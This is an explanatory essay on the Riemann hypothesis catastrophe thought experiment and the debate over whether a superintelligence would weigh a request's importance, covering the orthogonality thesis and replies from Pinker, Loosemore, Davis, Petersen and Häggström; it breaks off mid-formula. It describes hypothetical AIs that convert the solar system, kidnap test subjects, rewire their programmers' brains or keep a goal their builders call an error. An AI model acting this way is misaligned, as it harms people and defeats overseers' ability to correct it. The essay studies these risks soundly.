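# Can a superintelligent AI tell a critical problem from an idle question?

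## The question and its standard example

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment in which someone asks an artificial intelligence to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. More computing power would help with the proof, so the system converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

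The story is the standard example in a dispute over whether a superintelligence would see if someone needs an answer badly or is only curious, and set its effort accordingly. The request itself often does not show which. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all fields. Some people find the story absurd because a machine able to take the solar system apart should also be able to work out that nobody wanted the theorem proved that badly. Others agree that it could work this out but doubt that it would then act differently.

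### Where the story comes from

The example is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. The evidence for this is largely other people's recollections, and the closest thing in Minsky's own early writing is more general. Minsky (1984), in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, warned against letting a servant, programmed or otherwise, choose the means. He argued that the wider the range of methods open to the servant, the greater the chance that it has misread our goals and that we find out too late. His illustrations were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, and the piece does not mention a theorem or the conversion of a planet.

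The idea of turning resources into computers entered the example around 1990, if the engineer K. Eric Drexler remembers correctly. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler recalled, some twenty-five years later, a conversation with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, about how goals nest inside one another. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine that is trying to play perfect chess. The later story differs only in its subject.

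The earliest dated record of the Riemann version seems to be *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a message Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on 27 February 2001. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Minsky had both spoken at a Foresight Institute gathering in autumn 2000, and rumours had spread of a clash between them. In Yudkowsky's account, Minsky, who spoke second, raised the case of an AI that turns the solar system into "computronium" (matter arranged to compute) to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky tried to reply in the discussion. He also wrote in the message that he would name the scenario in a forthcoming paper and credit it to Minsky.

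That paper came out in June 2001 as Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work on how to build an AI that helps people and does not harm them. In its glossary, Yudkowsky wrote that, as he recalled, he first heard this version from Minsky in slightly different words. Later authors mostly cite a textbook. For example, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In this retelling, the machine consumes only the Earth, to build supercomputers that can search through proofs faster.

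Minsky's exact words are lost, or at least hard to find, but crediting him with the example seems fairly safe. Yudkowsky was present and wrote about it within months, and Drexler separately remembered the same idea with chess in place of the theorem. Minsky himself found such scenarios hard to take seriously, because he expected people to test an AI at length before using it.

### Goals, means and utility

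The outcome of the story depends on whether the proof is a final goal or an instrumental one. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. Minsky's infant wants water and learns to talk because talking brings it.

Yudkowsky called final and instrumental goals "supergoals" and "subgoals", and explained their relation by where their desirability comes from. An agent wants a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to something it already wants, and if it stops predicting this, it stops wanting the subgoal. This limits how much the agent will do for an instrumental goal. Somebody who wants a proof in order to win a bet will give up once the proof takes more effort than the bet is worth. A final goal has no such limit and can be constrained mainly by other final goals.

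A utility function puts this into numbers. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. In Yudkowsky's version, an outcome scores the sum, over all the agent's final goals, of how far the outcome fulfils each goal times how much that goal counts:

U(outcome) = weight₁ × fulfilment₁ + weight₂ × fulfilment₂ + …

The value of an action is then the average of U over its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Instrumental goals have no term in the formula and appear only in the choice of action, as steps worth taking toward results with high U.

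Which plan a system chooses can depend on what its utility function counts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an ordinary cluster of computers gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a proof and a converted solar system gives 91 per cent. If a system's utility function awards 1 for a proof and nothing for anything else, the cluster scores 0.90 and the solar system 0.91, so the system converts the solar system. Suppose the system also has the survival of humanity as a final goal, with a weight of one million, and humanity survives only if the system uses the cluster. The cluster then scores 1,000,000.90 and the solar system still scores 0.91. The mathematics of primes and the system's predictions of what each plan would do are the same in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that picks whichever feasible strategy ends in the highest-scoring state. Their term "indifferent"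 fits the first system's attitude. An agent is indifferent to a region of the universe when its utility function returns the same number whatever happens there.

No working mind could compute this sum in full. Yudkowsky treated it as a standard that a real goal system approximates, because thinking time is scarce. Spending more time thinking about a plan is itself an action, and whether it is a good one depends on what the extra thought is likely to bring. An agent could therefore, in principle, calculate how much effort a problem deserves.

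### Two ways to lose the solar system

Yudkowsky classed the scenario as a "subgoal stomp", his term for a case where pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was meant to serve. He saw two obvious ways it could happen.

In one of them, the proof is an instrumental goal. The system's final goals concern the good of people, and it tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis because someone asked it to and fulfilling requests helps people. Converting the solar system would then defeat the system's own goals, including the request, since nobody would be left to receive the proof. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks. The system would make this mistake only if it spent too little computation on checking the consequences of its plan, or lacked the knowledge to see that the plan would harm the people who live in the solar system.

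He proposed dealing with the shortage of computation by using a quick check to pick out the plans that need a thorough one. People do this all the time. They sense that they should check the pavement before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window, but feel no need to check anything before opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could count the grams of matter each plan would affect, and he thought even that would be enough to flag the conversion of a solar system for closer inspection.

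Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure became much less likely as intelligence grew, because a system clever enough to convert the solar system would also be clever enough to notice that doing so is unfriendly. He also expected that if systems were prone to such errors, their builders would see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory before a catastrophic one.

He wrote that this was his personal expectation, not the "conservative" assumption that a careful designer should build on. An AI without anything like the brain's dedicated machinery for perception might be several orders of magnitude worse than a human at recognising that an action is dangerous. A large effect might also slip through as a million small decisions, none big enough to trigger a check, although he doubted that any AI capable of real harm would still have this flaw. If a system had the power to do damage but not the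 sense to avoid it, he advised waiting, for years if need be, until its software or hardware had caught up. All of this was armchair reasoning about what intelligence involves, and in 2001 nobody had a system to test it on.

The other way is to make the proof a final goal of the system, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the part of the builders, but he was interested in what it would leave out. For the person asking, the proof is a subgoal. There has to be somebody to report it to, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people, the world's population at the time. If the builders make the proof a final goal, the machine gets the request without the reason for it, and that reason limited how much the proof was worth.

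Greater foresight does not help with this failure as it does with the first. Yudkowsky reserved the term "non-malicious mistake" for cases in which a system fails to achieve its own final goals, and a system whose only final goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis has not failed if it proves it. He thought the builders should prevent the error by giving the system the purpose of the task along with the task itself. He found milder forms of the error tempting, especially to people who want to control an AI and think a fixed command has fewer loopholes than an understanding of what the command is for. Whether a superintelligence could hold so narrow a goal is a separate dispute. The best-known answer on one side is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

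Earlier in the same work, Yudkowsky also argued that the story's force depends on its audience. A sceptic tells it to show that some one-paragraph definition of good behaviour is inadequate, and it works because everyone listening, like the sceptic, already knows that the machine has behaved badly. Yudkowsky suggested that much of the difficulty might go away if builders could give an AI a full understanding of whatever in people makes that judgement, but that is a demanding condition.

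### Recognising, weighing and acting

To put the right amount of effort into a request, a system has to recognise how important the problem is, weigh that importance against the effort needed to solve it, and act on the result. Importance here means how much a solution is worth to the person asking, to other people, or to the system by its own goals. Effort here includes the computation, time and money that the system uses and the side effects that it imposes on others. In the Riemann story, those side effects make up nearly all of the effort.

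Yudkowsky's two systems fail at different steps. The short-sighted system may know that the proof is a minor matter, but it leaves the deaths out when it weighs the harm of pursuing it. The system with the proof as its final goal may recognise what the proof is worth to people, and may even be able to say how a sensible person would weigh it, but it acts on the value its own goal gives the proof. Asking whether this second system "knows that the problem is unimportant" is therefore ambiguous, since the problem is unimportant to humanity but supremely important by the system's own goals.

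A system can also make two opposite errors. Over-commitment is giving an idle question resources that only a critical problem would justify, and neglect is giving a critical problem only the effort that an idle question deserves. The Riemann story is famous as a case of over-commitment, but its short-sighted version contains both errors. The system uses a solar system's resources to work on the hypothesis and makes almost no effort to answer the far more pressing question of what its plan will do to the people in the way.

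A critical problem also doesn't justify unlimited effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an example of Soares's in which builders direct a highly capable AI to cure cancer, and it kidnaps people as test subjects or spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Few problems matter more to more people than cancer, but a system could recognize that and still badly misjudge how much harm is acceptable in curing it.

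Importance is easy to confuse with difficulty, which is how much work a solution takes, regardless of its value. The Riemann hypothesis is extremely difficult, but it hardly matters to someone who asks about it over coffee. When an allergic diner asks whether a sauce contains peanuts, the cook can answer in a second, but the diner's life may depend on the answer. A system that set its effort by difficulty alone would work hard on the hypothesis and answer the question about the sauce hastily. Difficulty is also usually easier to judge from the wording of a problem, because importance depends so much on who is asking and why.

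### The mushroom

The Riemann story has a weakness as a test of judgement because it is obvious that a proof is not worth the loss of the human race. In a second example, the stakes are smaller but the right answer is less obvious.

Someone sends an AI a photograph with the question "Is this mushroom poisonous?" The sender may be a hobbyist who saw the mushroom on a walk, left it there, and is curious what it is. A relaxed answer that gives the likely species, a few features to look for and perhaps a remark about lookalikes is fine here, because a mistake would only leave the hobbyist with the wrong name for the mushroom.

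Or the sender is a parent whose child has just eaten one. The parent may type the same four words, and is less likely to add an explanation because they are in a hurry.

The parent first needs to be told to call a poison centre or an ambulance and to keep what is left of the mushroom. The species matters little at first, and answering with a paragraph on gills and spore prints instead would be neglect, even if it were accurate. Giving a hobbyist an emergency response to an idle question is a milder error, since the hobbyist loses only a little time and perhaps some patience with the system. But if the system answered every question about nature this way, users would soon skip its warnings.

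The question is equally difficult in both cases because the mushroom and the photograph are the same. Only the importance differs, and it depends on a fact about a child that is not in the message. Even a system with entirely benevolent goals and ample foresight can fail here at the first step, recognizing that the problem is critical.

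## The view that a sense of priorities comes with intelligence

Many people who hear the Riemann story object that a machine intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would know not to do it just to prove a theorem. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle behind this objection the singularity paradox. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense".

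His example is a machine that scientists order to make all people happy. Anyone would take this as a request for things like health, money and loving relationships. The machine could also satisfy it with forced lobotomies, with surgery that fixes a smile on every face, or by killing everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. Yampolskiy supposed that it would pick whichever plan was fastest or took the least computation. The machine in the Riemann story instead uses all the computing power it can get, but both machines choose plans without counting the harm to people.

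Yampolskiy took the danger seriously and reviewed ways to deal with it. Others think the paradox shows that no such machine could exist. They argue for this in quite different ways, and some claim more than others.

### Intelligence as the weighing of goals

The shortest argument for this view rests on the definition of intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "self-refuting" to imagine, for example, an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Such scenarios require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet too dim to understand what people asked of it. In his view, choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context are what intelligence is, not extra features that engineers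 might forget to install.

Suppose a mathematician asks a human assistant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The assistant has other goals too, such as staying within the budget, leaving some of the department's computers free and not hurting anyone. An assistant who sacrificed all of these to the proof would be a fool, however good at mathematics. A sensible assistant could also tell a casual remark from a plea by someone whose career depends on the result. Pinker's definition therefore covers both recognising how important a request is and weighing that against the effort.

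But a definition only settles what to call a machine. A system that can find proofs, outwit people and take planets apart is just as dangerous whether or not people call it intelligent.

The definition also assumes that the system has conflicting goals. Elsewhere in the essay, Pinker argues against the fear that a superintelligence would want to dominate people by saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", since being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right, intelligence alone cannot make a machine care about the inhabitants of the solar system. A system whose utility function counts only the proof has no other goal to weigh against it, so converting the solar system is the action that best satisfies its goals. Pinker's argument supports only the claim that an intelligent system would weigh the goals it already has.

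Pinker relied on engineers to give the system the right goals. Much like Minsky, he found it absurd that people gifted enough to build such a system would give it control of the world without testing it. He pointed out that rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This may be a good reason for calm, but it supports trust in the builders rather than in the machine. Governments and engineers also lowered those rates partly by studying past accidents, and nobody would be left to study the loss of the solar system.

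### A machine that knows it can be wrong

Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Hibbard wanted to build machines whose most fundamental emotion was love for people, so that they would try to make people happy. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if programmers trained a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones and wired it into a superintelligence as its motivation. The network might put a microscopic smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. The AI would seem to work well during development, but once it had the technology, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

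Hibbard replied in 2006 that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky later answered that people who make this objection imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He argued that the AI could distinguish the two kinds of face in its model of the world and still keep making smiley faces, because the network that scores its plans does not distinguish them.

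Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, retold this exchange and took Hibbard's side. He saw no need for a ghost, because programmers could write "checking code" that compares the AI's motivation code with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had himself called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore wondered why an AI meant to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking them.

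Loosemore's main argument concerns the design that he thought Yudkowsky and others took for granted. Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, derives new statements by logic, and chooses actions by expected utility. He accused its theorists of giving it a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, the system can be uncertain about the world and attach probabilities to its conclusions, but nothing in the context can make it doubt the reasoning that produced them.

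A superintelligence would know that this doctrine is false. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundary, that its probabilities may contain errors, and that it has to cut searches short for lack of resources, so its conclusions can depend on where it happened to stop. Suppose the programmers discover the plan for the solar system and tell the machine that the plan is plainly not what they meant and must have come from a design error. Loosemore thought the catastrophe stories make sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. A machine that knew it was fallible and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would contain a contradiction, and he expected it to notice this and redesign itself.

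The new design would be a "swarm relaxation" system, his term for a large number of small elements linked by weak constraints. Each constraint favours some combinations of the elements' states over others but can be overridden, and the elements keep changing state until together they satisfy the constraints as well as possible. The system's goals work in the same way as the rest of its thinking, so no single statement of a goal can control it.

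The request to prove the theorem would pull the system towards finding a proof. The request's casual tone, the electricity bill, the other people waiting for the computers and the objections of everyone on Earth would pull it towards restraint. The system might settle on a few days of computing and a progress report. Loosemore counted about seven billion working examples of this design, namely human beings, but no logical system with general intelligence near the human level.

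All this works well against Yudkowsky's short-sighted system, which wants to help people but is mistaken about how. Such a system ought to treat the programmers' protest as strong evidence against its plan, and knowing that it can be wrong gives it a reason to listen. Loosemore therefore has a good case that an intelligent system would recognise a blunder and reconsider.

The usual reply is that a system with the proof as its final goal can admit everything Loosemore asks it to and still pursue the proof. It can agree that its reasoning is fallible and that the programmers consider its goal an error, because neither admission makes the proof less valuable by the standard of that goal. If it doubts its reasoning, it will check again whether converting the solar system is the best way to get a proof. The system didn't arrive at its final goal by reasoning, so evidence that it reasons badly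 cannot overturn the goal. Loosemore's hope that the machine would repair itself has the same weakness. The machine has reason to remove flaws that hinder its search for the proof, but its goal of getting the proof doesn't hinder that search.

Swarm relaxation also depends on the network having the right constraints. If none of them concerns the people in the way, the network will settle on a decision that ignores those people, however many other constraints it takes into account. Loosemore's seven billion human examples show that a mind of this kind can have a sense of proportion, but they also include people who neglect their children and people who kill over a parking space. And if context can reshape a system's goals, its builders also have to worry about where those goals will end up after many revisions.

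### Ethics as one more thing to learn

Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, discussed the Riemann case in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had warned in the book that giving a machine human values would be very difficult. He argued that a programmer would have to define a term like "happiness" all the way down to mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Davis thought this sounded like the 1960s arguments against any machine intelligence. Computer vision faces the same difficulty, and Bostrom assumes that AI researchers will overcome it there.

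Davis thought understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to make sense of stories. It would also need it to manipulate people, because a machine that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be extremely good at manipulation.

Davis thought that a machine that understood morality could easily be made to follow it, and he proposed a rule for doing so. The builders would choose a group of admirable people, all of them dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences, and instruct it not to do anything that most of these people would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would learn what they were like from their biographies. Davis pointed out that people acquire their own moral sense partly in this way. He offered the rule only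 as a minimum standard that would keep a machine from exterminating or enslaving us.

The rule would stop a machine from destroying the solar system to prove a theorem. If the list included Abraham Lincoln and Marie Curie, the machine could be confident that neither would have allowed it. But the rule is too coarse for most questions of priority. Lincoln probably wouldn't have seriously disapproved of a wasted week of computing time. The rule also does little to prevent neglect, because it only forbids things. It would not stop a system from answering the parent's question about the mushroom with a paragraph on gills unless the system had already inferred that a child was in danger.

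Davis put the idea more simply five years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He argued that any machine with intelligence comparable to ours would need common sense, and that a machine with common sense would see that there is "no point" in turning the world into paperclips. One objection is that philosophers have failed to solve ethics in two thousand years. Davis answered that a machine only needs to understand ethics well enough to avoid doing anything spectacularly foolish or evil, which doesn't require the ultimate solution.

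This view is plausible as a claim about what a machine could understand, but less so as a claim about what it would want. Rob Bensinger drew this distinction in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply to Davis's review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Bensinger had already written an essay against Loosemore, and he thought Davis made the same mistake.

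MIRI also rejected the comparison with vision. Researchers can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles. Progress in ethics is harder to measure because people disagree about the answers, and a moral failing need not make a machine less powerful. This last point seems the strongest in the reply. Builders notice when a robot misjudges distances because it walks into walls, but a system that misjudges how much a theorem matters can still be excellent at proving theorems. Commercial pressure may help a little, since a company has every reason to fix an assistant that keeps misreading its customers. But it will help less with mistakes that are rare and hard to see, such as converting the solar system.

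MIRI saw a further problem in how the builders would install Davis's rule, using the example of a machine meant to do what Gandhi would want. If the builders write this in before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and may get them wrong. If they wait until the machine can work out what the words mean, they depend on a powerful machine that has no safeguards yet. Systems that learn what words mean from large amounts of text have partly eased the first difficulty, since nobody has to write the definitions. The second remains, because the builders still need to know that the machine acts on the rule as well as understanding it.

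Davis's argument thus gives good support to the claim that a superintelligent AI would recognise which problems are important, but little to the claim that it would act on that knowledge. Davis himself did not rely entirely on the machine's moral sense. He also wanted an off switch that it could not block, and he did not want any program to have a "blank check" on the world's resources. In the 2019 interview he said he would change his mind if certain types of AI system were found to inherently turn to the single-minded pursuit of their own purposes. He thought this wildly unlikely, but agreed that it was an empirical question.

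### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

The arguments of Pinker, Loosemore and Davis all have difficulty with a machine that simply has different goals. The philosopher Steve Petersen addressed the goals themselves in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), arguing that a superintelligence would have to work out its own final goals by reasoning, and that this reasoning might well make it ethical.

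He began by observing that hardly any goal is as simple as it sounds. A machine built to maximise paperclips needs to know whether staples count and whether a paperclip can be twenty nanometres long. It also needs to know whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip, because all of it has been turned into paperclips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn the answers.

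However, learning a final goal looks impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. Otherwise, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen called this Hume's dilemma, because David Hume held that beliefs cannot influence goals unless there is already some other goal.

Petersen's solution is coherence. People begin with vague ends, such as being happy, and make them specific by fitting them with their other ends and what they know about the world. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and company over money, and we think the change is an improvement. Petersen held that coherence is substantive enough to guide this kind of reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

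He saw the same process in a method that Bostrom favoured for teaching values to an AI. The AI considers many possible utility functions and averages them, giving each a weight according to how likely it is to be the right one. The invented numbers for the theorem, a 90 per cent chance of a proof with the cluster and 91 per cent with the solar system, show what this can do. Suppose the system is 99 per cent sure that only the proof counts. It gives 1 per cent to the other utility function, in which the survival of humanity also counts, with a weight of one million. The two plans then score as follows:

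Cluster: 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 1,000,000.90 = 10,000.90

Solar system: 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.91

Even a small chance, in the system's estimate, that people matter this much is enough to save them. The calculation assumes that the two utility functions share a scale, and that something has led the system to set the chance at 1 per cent rather than zero. Petersen conceded that it was a mystery how to specify the standard for the "right" function, or how the system would update its probabilities.

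His boldest step is to extend coherence beyond a single mind. He borrowed the case of Hortense from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent cannot treat its future selves like this, so it needs goals that they will share.

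For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so a coherent machine would want its descendants to share its goals too. Petersen then applied the same reasoning to the machine's human designers. They gave the machine its goals, as it would for its successors, so working out its own goals partly means working out what they wanted. A paperclip machine would work out that people want paperclips for holding paper together, and would make useful ones. Since there is also no sharp line between the designers and other people, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thought was close to ethical reasoning.

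If this view is correct, it suggests that a machine would act on important problems as well as recognise and weigh them, because it would adopt the priorities it works out. A machine asked for a proof would look into why somebody wanted it and learn from that how much the proof mattered.

The Riemann hypothesis is close to the worst case for the argument. Petersen made an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely at the start, and wrote that if such a goal could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Mathematicians can state the hypothesis exactly in a formal language, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the goal of producing such a proof leaves no vagueness for coherence to resolve. The request for a proof is vague about who needs it, how soon, and what resources it justifies. But only a system whose final goal is to help the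 person asking has to resolve that vagueness, and such a system is the easier of Yudkowsky's two cases.

The step back to the designers is also doubtful, because an agent can know why it was created without adopting that purpose. For example, a woman who learns that her parents had her to take over the farm can still become a dentist. Petersen knew that his argument depends on every step, and he put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

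### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who say that a superintelligence would escape our control mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given goal without questioning the goal.

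Human intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Müller and Cannon noted that people often do this when two goals conflict and they have to decide which is more important, which is the judgement the theorem request calls for. A mathematician who has devoted their life to the Riemann hypothesis can begin to wonder whether it matters more than their marriage. Müller and Cannon considered several ways in which a superintelligence might fail to reflect like this. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect without ever revising a goal, or revise a goal without acting on the change. They thought all of these conflicted with the fact that people do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

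They also doubted that instrumental intelligence alone could be so dangerous. A chess program can play far better than any human even though it has no information about anything beyond the board. A program that threatened humanity would have to understand much more, including people and their intentions, and they thought it arbitrary to suppose that this understanding would not extend to its own goals. They still thought that a badly designed or badly used instrumental system could do very significant damage.

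Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, agreed in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so. But he thought it would rarely revise them, because it would need a criterion to decide whether another goal is better, and that criterion would be its current goal. A machine whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis would compare its chances of finding a proof if it kept that goal with its chances if it switched to, say, preserving ecosystems. It would nearly always keep the goal it had.

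Häggström described one exception. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser changes its final goal, but only because that is the way to get the most paperclips.

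Häggström also answered Müller and Cannon's charge of arbitrariness. They had asked why an AI whose goal is to win at Go should realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replied that the AI can consider the second thought. But to an agent that values only won games, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought is false, and intelligence helps a machine avoid false conclusions.

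The appeal to human experience is weaker than it looks because people, unlike these machines, have many goals, none of which is clearly final, so they can always judge one goal by the others. Häggström left open whether people have final goals at all. A superintelligence with a similar mix of goals could probably reason its way out of over-commitment as people do, and Pinker's and Loosemore's arguments would apply to it too. But whether it has such a mix depends on how its builders made it, not just on how intelligent it is.

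Häggström's case would fail if what he called the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. Moral truths would have to exist independently of anybody's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If all three were true, a machine might well see that a proof is not worth the loss of the human race, and stop. Häggström was sceptical of the Tall Order but did not rule it out. He also admitted that his own reasoning was somewhat circular, because it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal.

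The priorities of such a machine might still differ from ours. Häggström cited a possibility raised by Bostrom, that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Davis had a similar worry about any machine that looked for a higher ethics than the human kind. He wrote that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

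## The view that knowing what matters does not decide what a system does

Häggström's answer to Müller and Cannon rests on an older idea, that what an agent knows does not determine what it wants. If this is right, a superintelligence could understand that a question was idle and still use a planet's resources to answer it, or understand that a question was critical and think about it for only a second.

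### Belief, desire and the orthogonality thesis

The idea goes back to Hume, who thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Somebody who believes the house is on fire runs outside because they also want to live. On this view, the same applies to beliefs about what is good. A machine could believe that sparing the solar system would be right and lack any desire that would make this a reason to hold back.

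Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, drew support from Hume for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he argued that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. It is easy to conceive of an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

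He suspected that people find these machines hard to believe in because they judge only by human minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. He also borrowed an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines whose covers show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. People can make the same mistake about importance. Whether a theorem matters less than a human life depends on the goals of whoever is ranking them, even though it feels as if any sufficiently good mind would detect that it does.

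Bostrom described three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might already have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs. An agent might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or someone might build a system that plans extremely well but is so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires. He said the thesis could also hold if there are objective moral facts, because an agent might lack some faculty that is needed to grasp them but not to plan.

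*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* disputes that last suggestion. It argues that a machine that takes over the Earth would have to know calculus. If the machine can discover mathematical facts, which are not facts about nature, it should be able to discover moral facts too. This makes it seem less likely that the machine would lack the faculty, provided there are moral facts to find. Even then, Bensinger's reply to Davis applies, because the machine could understand morality without becoming moral.

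Bostrom qualified the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system probably couldn't have very complex goals, because they take up memory. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, requires only that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs. Some designs suit only some goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent design, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to have the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.

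*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this claim about possibility to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The criticism is fair when someone argues that way. The thesis doesn't show how likely a proof-obsessed machine is, and it allows for a superintelligence with excellent priorities or terrible ones. It does mean that we can't be confident a machine will get its priorities right just because it is clever.

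### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger's essay against Loosemore, *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), turns this bare possibility into a warning about how people would actually build such a machine. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. A superintelligence could work out what people mean by a request, perhaps better than they could themselves.
2. What it does with that knowledge depends on the criteria by which it ranks outcomes.
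3. It inherits those criteria from a "seed", a much simpler AI that programmers write and that then improves itself.
4. The programmers have to write the seed's criteria while their own understanding of human values is imperfect, and before there is a superintelligence to consult.
5. When the machine considers changing its criteria, it judges the change by the criteria it already has.

It follows that if the programmers get the criteria wrong, the finished machine will probably know, and will carry on anyway. It can predict how horrified they would be, but their horror does not affect its ranking.

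Telling the seed to adopt human values once it can understand them has the same problem as Davis's rule, because the programmers would have to code the instruction before the seed understood it. If one of their rough indicators of human values is slightly inaccurate, the seed will develop towards the wrong values.

Bensinger also expected machines to become competent before they acquired good values, because moral failings need not hold a machine back the way mistakes about the world do. MIRI gave Davis much the same reason. This answers Loosemore's objection that a machine so confused about human happiness would be too confused to outwit anybody. A machine that fails to outwit people does badly by its own criteria and so has reason to improve, but failing to respect people doesn't count against it under those criteria.

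Bensinger is right that if an AI has the wrong goal, intelligence won't correct it. But his case that the goal would be wrong assumes that programmers write the goal first and the machine comes to understand people later. If someone did write a seed AI that cared about its programmers' real intentions, everything it later learned about people would help it carry out those intentions.

### What the score contains

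A hypothetical agent's utility function awards 1 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Its probability of success, using invented numbers, is 0.90 with one data centre and 0.99 with all the world's computers. These are also its expected scores, so it takes all the computers. If asked whether the hospitals and banks that were using them would object, the agent would answer correctly, but this knowledge does not affect its choice because its score does not depend on whether they object.

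Now give the agent a different score, in which V is what the proof is worth to the people who want it:

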